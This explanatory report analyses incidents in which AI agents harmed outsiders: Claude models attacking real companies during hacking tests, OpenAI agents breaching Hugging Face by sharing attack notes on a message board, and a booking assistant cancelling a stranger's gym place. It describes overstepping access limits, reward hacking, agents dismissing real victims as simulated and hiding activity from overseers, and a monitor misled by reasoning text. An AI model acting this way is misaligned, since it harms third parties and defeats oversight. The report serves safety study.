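The removal has attracted most of the attention because it has an identifiable victim, but the early bookings probably harmed other people too. A limit on advance booking exists to give everyone a chance at popular classes. A customer who can book months ahead takes places before others are able to try, and those people would not know they had lost anything.

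The assistant was meant to have internet access, because a booking assistant needs it to work. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, its user had not approved the changes that bypassed the booking limit.

Although the harm was small, this case shows that an agent can take a shortcut that harms an outsider without a hacking test to prompt it. One anecdote can't show that this is common. AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be true of break-ins that last ten hours or more, as Anthropic's did, but the gym assistant used a security flaw against a stranger with no instruction to attack anything and no fictional scenario to confuse it.

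### What the incident rates show

Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations tested and counted. It can't be a measure of how well the models behave, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets.

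The largest difference is internet access. All of AISI's agents had it. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude *could have* obtained access, but its July report does not give the number in which the connection was actually open. An agent in a properly sealed environment cannot harm outsiders whatever its inclinations, so any sealed runs in the total lower the rate without revealing anything about the agent.

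The measured rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Those incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though the number of known break-ins had risen by one.

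The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including opening accounts with outside providers and setting up a server that did not work. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total might be close to zero, because its agents' most serious attempts failed. AISI's test therefore had a far higher rate but did much less known damage than Anthropic's, in which Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records.

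The tasks also differed in difficulty. AISI ran one hard challenge repeatedly, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, and an agent that can capture the flag in the normal way has less reason to look outside that scope. When Anthropic later built a simulated task whose only solution lay out of scope, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The task was designed to provoke this behaviour, so these rates do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary work. But they show that the rate of one in 23,500 is low in large part because it includes runs in which the agent had no reason to misbehave.

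Searches can miss incidents, so the number of known cases is a minimum. AISI was able to combine automated scanning with expert reading for all 122 of its runs. Anthropic had to rely on AI models to go through its transcripts, and the first attempt missed an incident, so its figure is also a minimum. The list of known cases has grown mainly when a company decided to look for them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public reports, warns that much more severe incidents may exist that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. There is no rate for everyday use, because nobody has counted the bookings that an assistant made without harming other customers.

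Comparing models within AISI's test is more informative because they faced the same ranges with the same access. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3%. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs. The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest looks real, and it agrees with Anthropic's finding that, of the models it tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to act against outsiders.

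The exact percentages are less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and one agent may have raised the count for several others. The other five models had no incidents, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the 44 runs had been independent, a true rate as high as 7% would still produce no incidents about one time in 20.

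### The cases side by side

| Agent | Assigned task | Route taken | Outsider | Known harm | Internet access intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Capture the flag | Published a malicious package | Owners of 15 machines, including a security company | Package ran on all 15; agent entered the company's database | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Capture the flag | Attacked a real company with the target's name | That company and its users | Data copied, records deleted | No |
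| Anthropic research model | Capture the flag | Searched for other targets | One company | Application broken into | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Capture the flag | Broke in after failing to abort the task | Third parties | Unauthorised access | No |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Capture the flag | Attacked a real site with the target's name | Website owner | Site broken into and operated | No |
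| Google Gemini | Hacking test | Used guessed or exposed credentials | Three organisations | Unauthorised access; reportedly no data taken | No |
| Meta Muse Spark | Hacking test | Exploited a security flaw | One company | Break-in; extent of damage unclear | No |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Capture the flag on a cyber range | Fake identities, malicious code, outside accounts | Software maintainers, GitHub and its users | Deception and clean-up; no lasting harm found | Yes |
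| ROME | Training tasks | Mined cryptocurrency; no link to reward shown | None identified | Computing power lost by the developer | No |
| OpenAI research agent | Research on medicine spending | Bypassed access blocks; cheating not shown | Australian government | Non-public files read, files written | Presumably |
| Gym assistant | Book a class and move up a waiting list | Cancelled a stranger's place | Another gym member | Lost place on the list | Yes |

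## How training and impossible tasks lead agents to outside systems

In most of these cases, something had gone wrong with the task before the agent harmed anyone. Claude could not reach its fictional targets, the Medicare agent kept running into access blocks, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks with no solution. But most failed tasks end in nothing worse than a low score. For a failure to end on a stranger's server, several things have to happen:

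1. The intended route fails, or the agent comes to believe that it will.
2. The agent keeps searching instead of giving up.
3. An unintended route is within reach, such as an open network connection.
4. Somebody outside the task has something useful, such as a file, a password or a computer.
5. The scorer pays for the result, however the agent got it.
6. If this happens during training, the reward makes the agent more likely to do it again.

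The evidence for these steps is uneven. OpenAI has counted how often misbehaviour occurred alongside unsolved tasks and long searches. Records of individual incidents show which route was open and what the outsider had. The claim that rewards in training built the habit is harder to establish and rests partly on inference.

### The missing files of May 2026

Most of this chain had appeared in OpenAI's training two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't open the files, and OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the files through the internal package service. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the service.

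On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. The next day a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file. This agent had a permitted route to the web, but it searched in several ways and found nothing. It then reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using an access token that belonged to a Hugging Face user and was already exposed online.

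The token's owner had no part in OpenAI's training run. The agent turned to the token because the file was missing, the agent had web access, and the token might help. OpenAI does not say whether the agent found the file or earned any reward, so the episode is evidence of how an agent comes to use an outsider's resources, but it does not show that training rewarded the agent for doing so.

Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own. By 26 May, some had used the package service to reach the internet, partly by using what they had read. OpenAI says the agents that built a new message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier notes and internet access were available. The agents therefore probably got the idea from training, although one could also have thought of it independently.

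### The value of a one-in-twenty chance

Suppose a task is impossible by the intended route, so that route succeeds with probability 0, while an outside route succeeds with probability 0.05. If success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0 × 1 = 0 for staying within scope and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for going outside it. This makes impossible tasks dangerous, because the outside route has the higher expected reward however much it harms outsiders, whose losses are not included in either figure.

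If the objective subtracts a harm term, H, whenever the agent tries the outside route, that route is worth 0.05 − H. At H = 0.05, it is worth the same as staying within scope and failing, and above that the agent does better to stay within scope.

The agent switches to the intended route when the harm term, H, exceeds the outside route's advantage in chance of success. If the intended route worked 4% of the time, any H above 0.01 would be enough to keep the agent on it. If it worked 90% of the time, the agent would have no reason to go outside even without a harm term. Accidentally setting an impossible task therefore raises the H needed to protect outsiders.

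The threshold also depends on when the objective penalizes the harm. If it subtracts H only for attempts that succeed, the outside route is worth 0.05 × (1 − H), so H has to exceed 1. The number of attempts can matter too. An agent that can try 14 independent outside routes, each with a 5% chance of working, has about a 51% chance that at least one will work. If the objective subtracts H once for all the attempts together, H has to exceed 0.51. If it subtracts H for every attempt, the threshold is still 0.05.

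Few agents actually do this calculation, so it is more useful as a description of what training rewards. When the intended route never succeeds, every successful attempt in the training data is a shortcut, so training can reinforce only shortcuts.

### Unsolved tasks and long searches

After the intrusion, OpenAI compared the tasks that agents had discussed on their message board with its records of which tasks any model had ever solved. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) remained unsolved after many attempts, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

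That is a very strong association, but it probably exaggerates the effect of failure itself. Agents that solve their task submit the answer and stop, while those that can't solve it keep running and so have more time to come across the board. Some of the 198 tasks may also be too hard for current models rather than impossible, though an agent stuck on one may not be able to tell the difference.

The agents' own reasoning supports a causal link. METR quotes one that recognised the attack as out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave two reasons, the impossibility of the task and the fact that agents like it had already joined in.

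OpenAI also looked at persistence by comparing agents with different reasoning allowances, some far larger than its products offer. The share of agents that took part in the message board rose with the allowance. This is better evidence than the comparison between tasks because OpenAI chose the allowances. Still, a long search might make an agent more willing to break the rules, or it might only give the agent more chances to find the board. OpenAI describes its agents as turning to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which fits the first explanation, but participation rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

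Sometimes an agent persists at least partly because its environment gives it no way to stop. According to Anthropic, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task first tried to abort when it found that its target was no longer accessible, and tried seven more times later in the run.

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulate a similar chain by multiplying the probabilities of five events: the agent chooses a shortcut, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and goes undetected. In their model, the difficulty of the task affects only whether the agent chooses a shortcut. If difficulty also keeps agents searching for longer, as OpenAI's data suggest, it gives them more time to escape and find access, and the simulation understates the danger of hard tasks. The simulation can't show whether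 difficulty has this wider effect, because Ozer and colleagues assumed its probabilities rather than estimating them from real incidents.

### What training paid for

OpenAI used AI to review the chains of thought from past training runs of the models involved in the intrusion. It found agents that had earned reward by going outside the permitted environment.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and look at the outputs. It found a way into where the copy was stored, copied the code into its submission and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site that had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. OpenAI reports that the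 model also received positive reward in cases like this one.

The second task, like the spreadsheet task of 8 May, could not be done with the tools provided. This time the scorer rewarded the result, and every step in the chain occurred, except that no outsider was involved.

In a retrospective review, OpenAI also found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often during part of one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the intrusion. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

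These trends are consistent with reward having strengthened the habit, but they don't prove it. OpenAI examined this run because its model had later caused an incident, and it reports only part of the run. It had no matching run without the faulty tasks for comparison. Models also become more capable as they train, so an agent might probe more late in training because it has become better at probing. METR did not check this part of the account because the behaviour's origins in training were outside its remit.

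In controlled experiments for *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on difficult programming problems. They first trained the models on documents about the testing software, including facts that made it possible to fake a pass. During reinforcement learning, the models earned reward for passing tests they could pass by faking, though nobody told them to cheat at this stage. A stricter set of tests, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the programs worked. In all four models, the pass rate on the rewarded tests rose above the pass rate on the strict tests, and known tricks accounted for most of the difference.

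The habit then spread to models without this training. Hu and colleagues gave other agents ten programs by one of the trained models as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in about 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. When each agent learned from the previous agent's work, honest solutions to ordinary problems gradually diluted the tricks. Hard problems left fewer honest solutions to copy, and in several chains the tricks persisted after the original model was no longer in the chain. Difficult problems may therefore both lead an agent to look for a shortcut and leave the next agent little else to imitate.

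An agent's willingness to take shortcuts can change even if it is never rewarded for taking one. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This training could increase or decrease reward hacking.

Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves beyond the task. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to reward hack, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. When the model learned to reward hack, it also began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. This makes it more plausible that an agent rewarded for cheating inside a test would later harm people outside one.

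### Tasks that the agent could have solved

Agents sometimes go out of scope even when their task is solvable. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

This rules out impossibility as a necessary condition, but difficulty could still be part of the cause, because a challenge can be hard even when the agent has the necessary instructions. If an agent had a 2% chance of success by the intended route and a 5% chance by an outside one, the outside route would still be the better choice under the calculation above.

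Agents also take shortcuts when the honest route is available but longer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that all had honest solutions. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. An honest search took about eight steps, but o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two. Several models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so difficulty seems to raise the rate of cheating but isn't required for it.

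Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that shared the same architecture and initial training. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V3, later trained mainly to imitate examples, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the rest of the models' later training also differed. Thaman's agents had no network access, so the study measures their tendency to cheat but provides no direct evidence about harm to outsiders.

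An impossible task alone also doesn't always lead an agent to outside systems. Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated software tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted this in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, but Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and could vary the details, which could explain small differences between models but probably not a range from 0% to 70%.

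### Anthropic's search for a root cause

Anthropic investigated where Mythos 5's behaviour had come from, concentrating on *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mythos 5 had reasoned like this when it decided that the real internet was a simulation.

Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times, and had an AI model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. During training, Claude Opus 5's average improved from about 4.4 to 1.7, and Mythos 5.1's from about 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic also searched the training records of five models for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The rate for Mythos 5 fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late on. It also fell for one other model and stayed at roughly 2.5% to 3% for the remaining three.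 Anthropic found no single root cause and concluded that its training did not obviously encourage the behaviour.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which could no longer be solved as intended because of a fault. While trying to finish these tasks, the model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and made up data. In one episode it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was, so no real person lost anything. But a model that learns to misuse other people's accounts in a simulation becomes dangerous if it mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

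This behaviour also became less common as training went on, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that probing increased. But the companies studied different models, and Anthropic mainly tracked how its models justified their actions, whereas OpenAI tracked the actions themselves. Reward could make an agent probe more without making its justifications any worse. Anthropic also counted milder cases only when the model recognised a constraint, so a model that stopped noticing constraints would appear to improve.

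Anthropic still suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. It also dropped a few tasks from Mythos 5's training that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It thinks this was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though neither explanation is confirmed.

The most direct test of the link between training and attacks on outsiders is a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic gave nine models a task with no honest solution, access to an internal package service, and notes from other agents explaining how to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. The eight ordinary models never attacked. The ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, attacked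 in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%).

All nine models had the same impossible task, open route and tempting outside target, so their training is the most likely explanation for the difference. It is less certain how far this applies to accidental rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained this model to cheat, while the faulty tasks in ordinary training are scattered among many sound ones. The rewarded shortcuts that OpenAI describes all took place on its own systems, so it remains an inference that rewarding a model for cheating there can lead it to break into someone else's server. The eight scores of zero are not very reassuring, since one belongs to Mythos 5, which had already attacked real companies.

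## What agents take into account about the people they affect

An impossible task helps explain why an agent looks beyond its environment, but not why it carries on when it finds somebody else's server there. It may fail to spare the server's owner in one of three ways:

1. It doesn't know that the owner is real, perhaps because it takes the server for part of an exercise.
2. It knows that the owner is real but assumes it has permission.
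3. It knows that the owner is real and has not given permission, and it proceeds anyway.

Different information should stop the agent in each case. If it has made an honest mistake about what is real, good evidence that the server belongs to a real company should stop it. If it assumes it has permission, that evidence should not stop it, but learning that nobody gave permission should. If it knows both facts and carries on, it is giving the owner's interests little or no weight.

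People disagree about what it means for an AI model to know something, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes did too. Here, "know" means only that the model has the information and draws the right conclusion from it, either in its reasoning or when asked.

### How Anthropic investigated its models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies four methods to the break-ins during Irregular's tests. The researchers read the models' chains of thought and used interpretability tools to turn the models' internal activity into words. They also paused transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. The fourth method was resampling, in which they re-ran a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with edited evidence, to see whether it acted differently.

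Resampling is the most useful of these for telling the three failures apart because it shows which information changes a model's actions, regardless of the reasons the model gives.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on the real PyPI registry, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. On the face of it, the model didn't know that it could hurt anyone.

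To test whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the run, meaning the text returned when the agent ran a command or opened a page. The copies saw one output at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and judged 79% of them to be from a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time. It attributed the evidence to the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address the question the other 27%.

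The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was writing freely. But even among the outputs it gave an opinion on, the original called fewer than 2% real.

A better defence of Mythos 5 is that it was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and the copies didn't see that prompt. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that it isn't in one. Suppose the prompt leaves it 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the odds are 99 to 4, or about 25 to 1, in favour of a simulation. After four independent outputs, they are 99 to 256, which favours the real internet. In practice, the outputs are not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation would fake many things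 at once, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The prompt may excuse its first conclusion, but does little to excuse its failure to seriously test that conclusion afterwards.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as it saw far more evidence that the internet was real. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Late in the run, after the system had condensed the long transcript for the second time, the share rose to about 40%. If the model had a settled belief that it was in a simulation, its answers should not have depended on how much of the transcript it could see.

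Other answers depended on who would read them or whether the researchers questioned them. When a question included an assurance that no operator would read the reply, the share of replies acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most.

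### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

Anthropic then edited the evidence at two points in the transcript, when Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach and when it was about to commit to the upload. The edits made the outputs look more real or more fake, for instance by adding genuine or bogus certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

At the second point, evidence of realism increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of re-runs to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, whichever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of re-runs, and again the evidence made no clear difference.

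The 88% is the proportion of re-runs that mentioned the possibility, not the probability that the model assigned to it. Mythos 5 might have written "may be real" while considering it unlikely. Even so, if the model had given much weight to possible victims, a large rise in expressed doubt should have made it somewhat more careful.

When the researchers added a line to a tool's output stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model did not upload the package by the original route in any re-run. In 22% of these re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

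Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly under any of the three failures. It avoided a target once it had an explicit statement that the target was real, which an agent wholly indifferent to outsiders would have no reason to do. But it went ahead when it had anything less than such a statement, like a hunter who fires into a rustling bush without knowing whether someone is there and makes little effort to find out. Anthropic calls this *recklessness*, which seems accurate.

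The encouraging result may show only that Mythos 5 was following the exercise's rules, with no particular concern for whoever owned the host. Ordinary network software doesn't report that a host is not a replica, so the model may have read the added line as a hint from the organisers that the host was off limits.

In Anthropic's later simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 decided that at least part of the situation was unreal in every run where it went on to do serious harm. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but assumed the people it met were bots or actors. This time the model was right that nobody could get hurt, but the second group shows that an agent may recognise that a server is real without recognising that the people it affects are real too.

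### The research model that stopped

Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into a company's application after the test environment shut down its intended target, spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) debating whether the internet it could reach was real. It ran experiments to find out and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

This conclusion was also biased, though less severely. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that debate to be real, while the original had judged only 31% real. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted the bias whenever the researchers asked about it.

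Much later, the model saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking. Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and always did when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. So whether the company was real did affect what the model did, but seeing a real name was usually not enough to make it stop.

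The original stop is more reassuring if the model makes each decision afresh. If it has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 further actions, which is still a lot for the company under attack, and 90% would stop within about 410. If the same bias affects every decision, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

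Anthropic also asked the model 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A commitment not to harm real people does little to protect them if the agent can convince itself that they are simulated.

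The model's behavior does not show that it was eager to attack anyone. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every re-run. When it could not quit and all the evidence it saw clearly indicated that the systems were real, it left them alone but always searched for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching like this will probably make a mistake eventually.

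### Claude Opus 4.7 and permission that nobody gave

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of assumed permission. It recognised that the company it was attacking was real and mentioned "real app users" in its reasoning. When Anthropic paused the attack and asked whether the company was a real, operating business, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time and was unsure the rest.

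The model had inferred this permission from the company's name and from being able to reach the company. Anthropic replayed key moments, and in only 1.5% of the re-runs the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation.

Resampling supports the model's account of its behavior. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of re-runs of the unedited transcript. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the rate (67%), as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases involved reading data rather than altering it or attacking the system. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

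Opus 4.7 therefore took some account of the company's refusal once it could see one. But a company doesn't consent to an attack by failing to put up a banner, and most people whom an agent might harm, like the gym member on the waiting list, have nowhere to put one.

The model's confidence also looks reckless given its own estimates of what it was attacking. When asked, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

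The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned similarly, though Anthropic has studied it less. It never described its surroundings as simulated. When questioned, it always said it was authorised, and it thought its targets were either machines built for the exercise (79%) or real organisations that had agreed to take part (21%). It considered the possibility that it was attacking somebody unconnected with the test in only about 1% of its reasoning passages.

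### The agents that knew and joined in

METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often described what they were doing as unintended, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some questioned whether taking part was ethical but did so anyway. METR based this finding on a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it's good evidence that agents could recognise the problem but weak evidence of how many did.

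Most of the agents sought information about the scorer, but many also tried to help their "peers", the other agents on the message board. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help others. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that keeping a vulnerability to itself might be unfair to agents with their own tasks and deadlines.

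That shows quite scrupulous consideration for others' interests, but it didn't extend to the people at Hugging Face, who had work and deadlines too. The agents could weigh a burden on someone else, so a general inability to look beyond their own scores can't explain how they treated outsiders. OpenAI trained agents to work together, which might explain why they gave one another's interests such weight, but METR did not investigate this.

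The evidence of altruism is limited. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR labelled, only 21 mentioned helping peers, while 44 were partly just exploring and 25 had an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of the work. An agent might also help the group because it expected help in return, though METR saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

A few agents showed restraint. One saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognized this as malicious and decided to have nothing to do with it. It had no information that the others lacked. METR describes no other agent that refused outright on such grounds. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents already established on the board did not join the attack, but METR doesn't say why.

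Other agents ruled out only particular actions. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, using email credentials it had found in the Modal customer's hijacked application. It first asked for consent on the message board. A different agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed it complied.

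The agent that issued the veto had also found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and extracted the first confidential data from the company's servers. It apparently objected to deceiving one researcher by email but not to breaking into the company that hosted the researcher's data. This looks more like a learned rule against a particular kind of conduct than a general concern for outsiders, though a single exchange isn't enough evidence to be sure.

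None of the agents told a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of doing so and found between three and six. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another saw no way to report what it had found and didn't look for one. Some alerted the other agents on the message board instead, as though those agents were the right ones to tell.

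### How far to trust the reasoning text

This evidence relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, and a chain of thought may leave out what actually drove a decision. Anthropic's interpretability tools hinted at such a gap. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), one tool's description of the model's internal activity indicated that the environment was real, though the accompanying text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

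When a model writes that it is in a simulation, the statement helps justify what it is about to do, so there is reason to suspect a rationalisation. A statement is more credible when it counts against the agent and doesn't help it continue, as when an agent writes that an attack is out of scope and then joins it. METR also found that the agents showed no sign of manipulating their chains of thought, although they were interested in falsifying records of their actions. In this respect, the evidence that OpenAI's agents knew what they were doing is stronger than the evidence that Mythos 5 didn't. Outsiders can't check all of it, however, because OpenAI limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

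Follow-up questions have the opposite problem, since they can suggest an answer to the model. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response than a pointed question about the real internet. It also asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had granted its authorisation, whether that covered a real company's live system, and what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The model conceded every time that it had overstepped. A model inclined to agree with its questioner might well have conceded this regardless of what it had believed before.

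Resampling avoids relying on the model's account, but the re-runs are artificial too. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool outputs. Each re-run also begins with a transcript full of the model's earlier actions, and Anthropic found that models tend to continue whatever they have been doing, so much so that a reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in 45% of re-runs, but that is therefore not the rate to expect from a fresh start. A complete simulation avoids this problem, but a model that decides nobody real is involved is then correct, so the test doesn't show how it would act on the real internet. It might behave better there, or it might make the same judgement and be wrong.

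AI models also did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions. The fall from 69% to 23% when Opus 4.7 saw the banner is one such comparison. The contrast between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5 is less clean, but it is too large for imperfect grading to be a likely explanation.

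### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Its argument was reasonable. The prompt was false, and because security exercises often include realistic details, a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. But the evidence for Claude's belief was mostly Claude's own writing. Anthropic published the account six days after identifying the incidents, before running the experiments that could test it.

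In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Mythos 5 no longer looked to the company like a model that the prompt had simply misled, because its copies could recognise the evidence and its actions hardly changed in response. In July Anthropic had noted that only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target, which was consistent with more advanced models responding better. The re-runs suggested that it may have stopped by luck.

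The July account was right that the false prompt and the open connection were causes, and Anthropic still sees no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The revised account also does not describe Mythos 5 as lying, because the researchers found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The same reasoning that had persuaded Anthropic in July also persuaded one of its AI monitors. When the company tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, compared with about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

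## How side-effect penalties are calculated

Claude Mythos 5 continued partly because it treated the people it might hurt as simulated. A side-effect penalty applies whether or not the agent treats people as real. It lowers the agent's score for changing things, whoever owns them, so it provides a version of the harm term, H, without anyone having to list the possible victims in advance. It is hard to decide what counts as a change and how heavily to penalize it. Researchers worked out much of the mathematics between 2018 and 2020, using agents that moved around small grids.

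### The general formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The *deviation*, d, measures how far the current state is from the baseline state, and the *weight*, β, sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. A designer must therefore choose a baseline, a way of measuring deviation and a weight.

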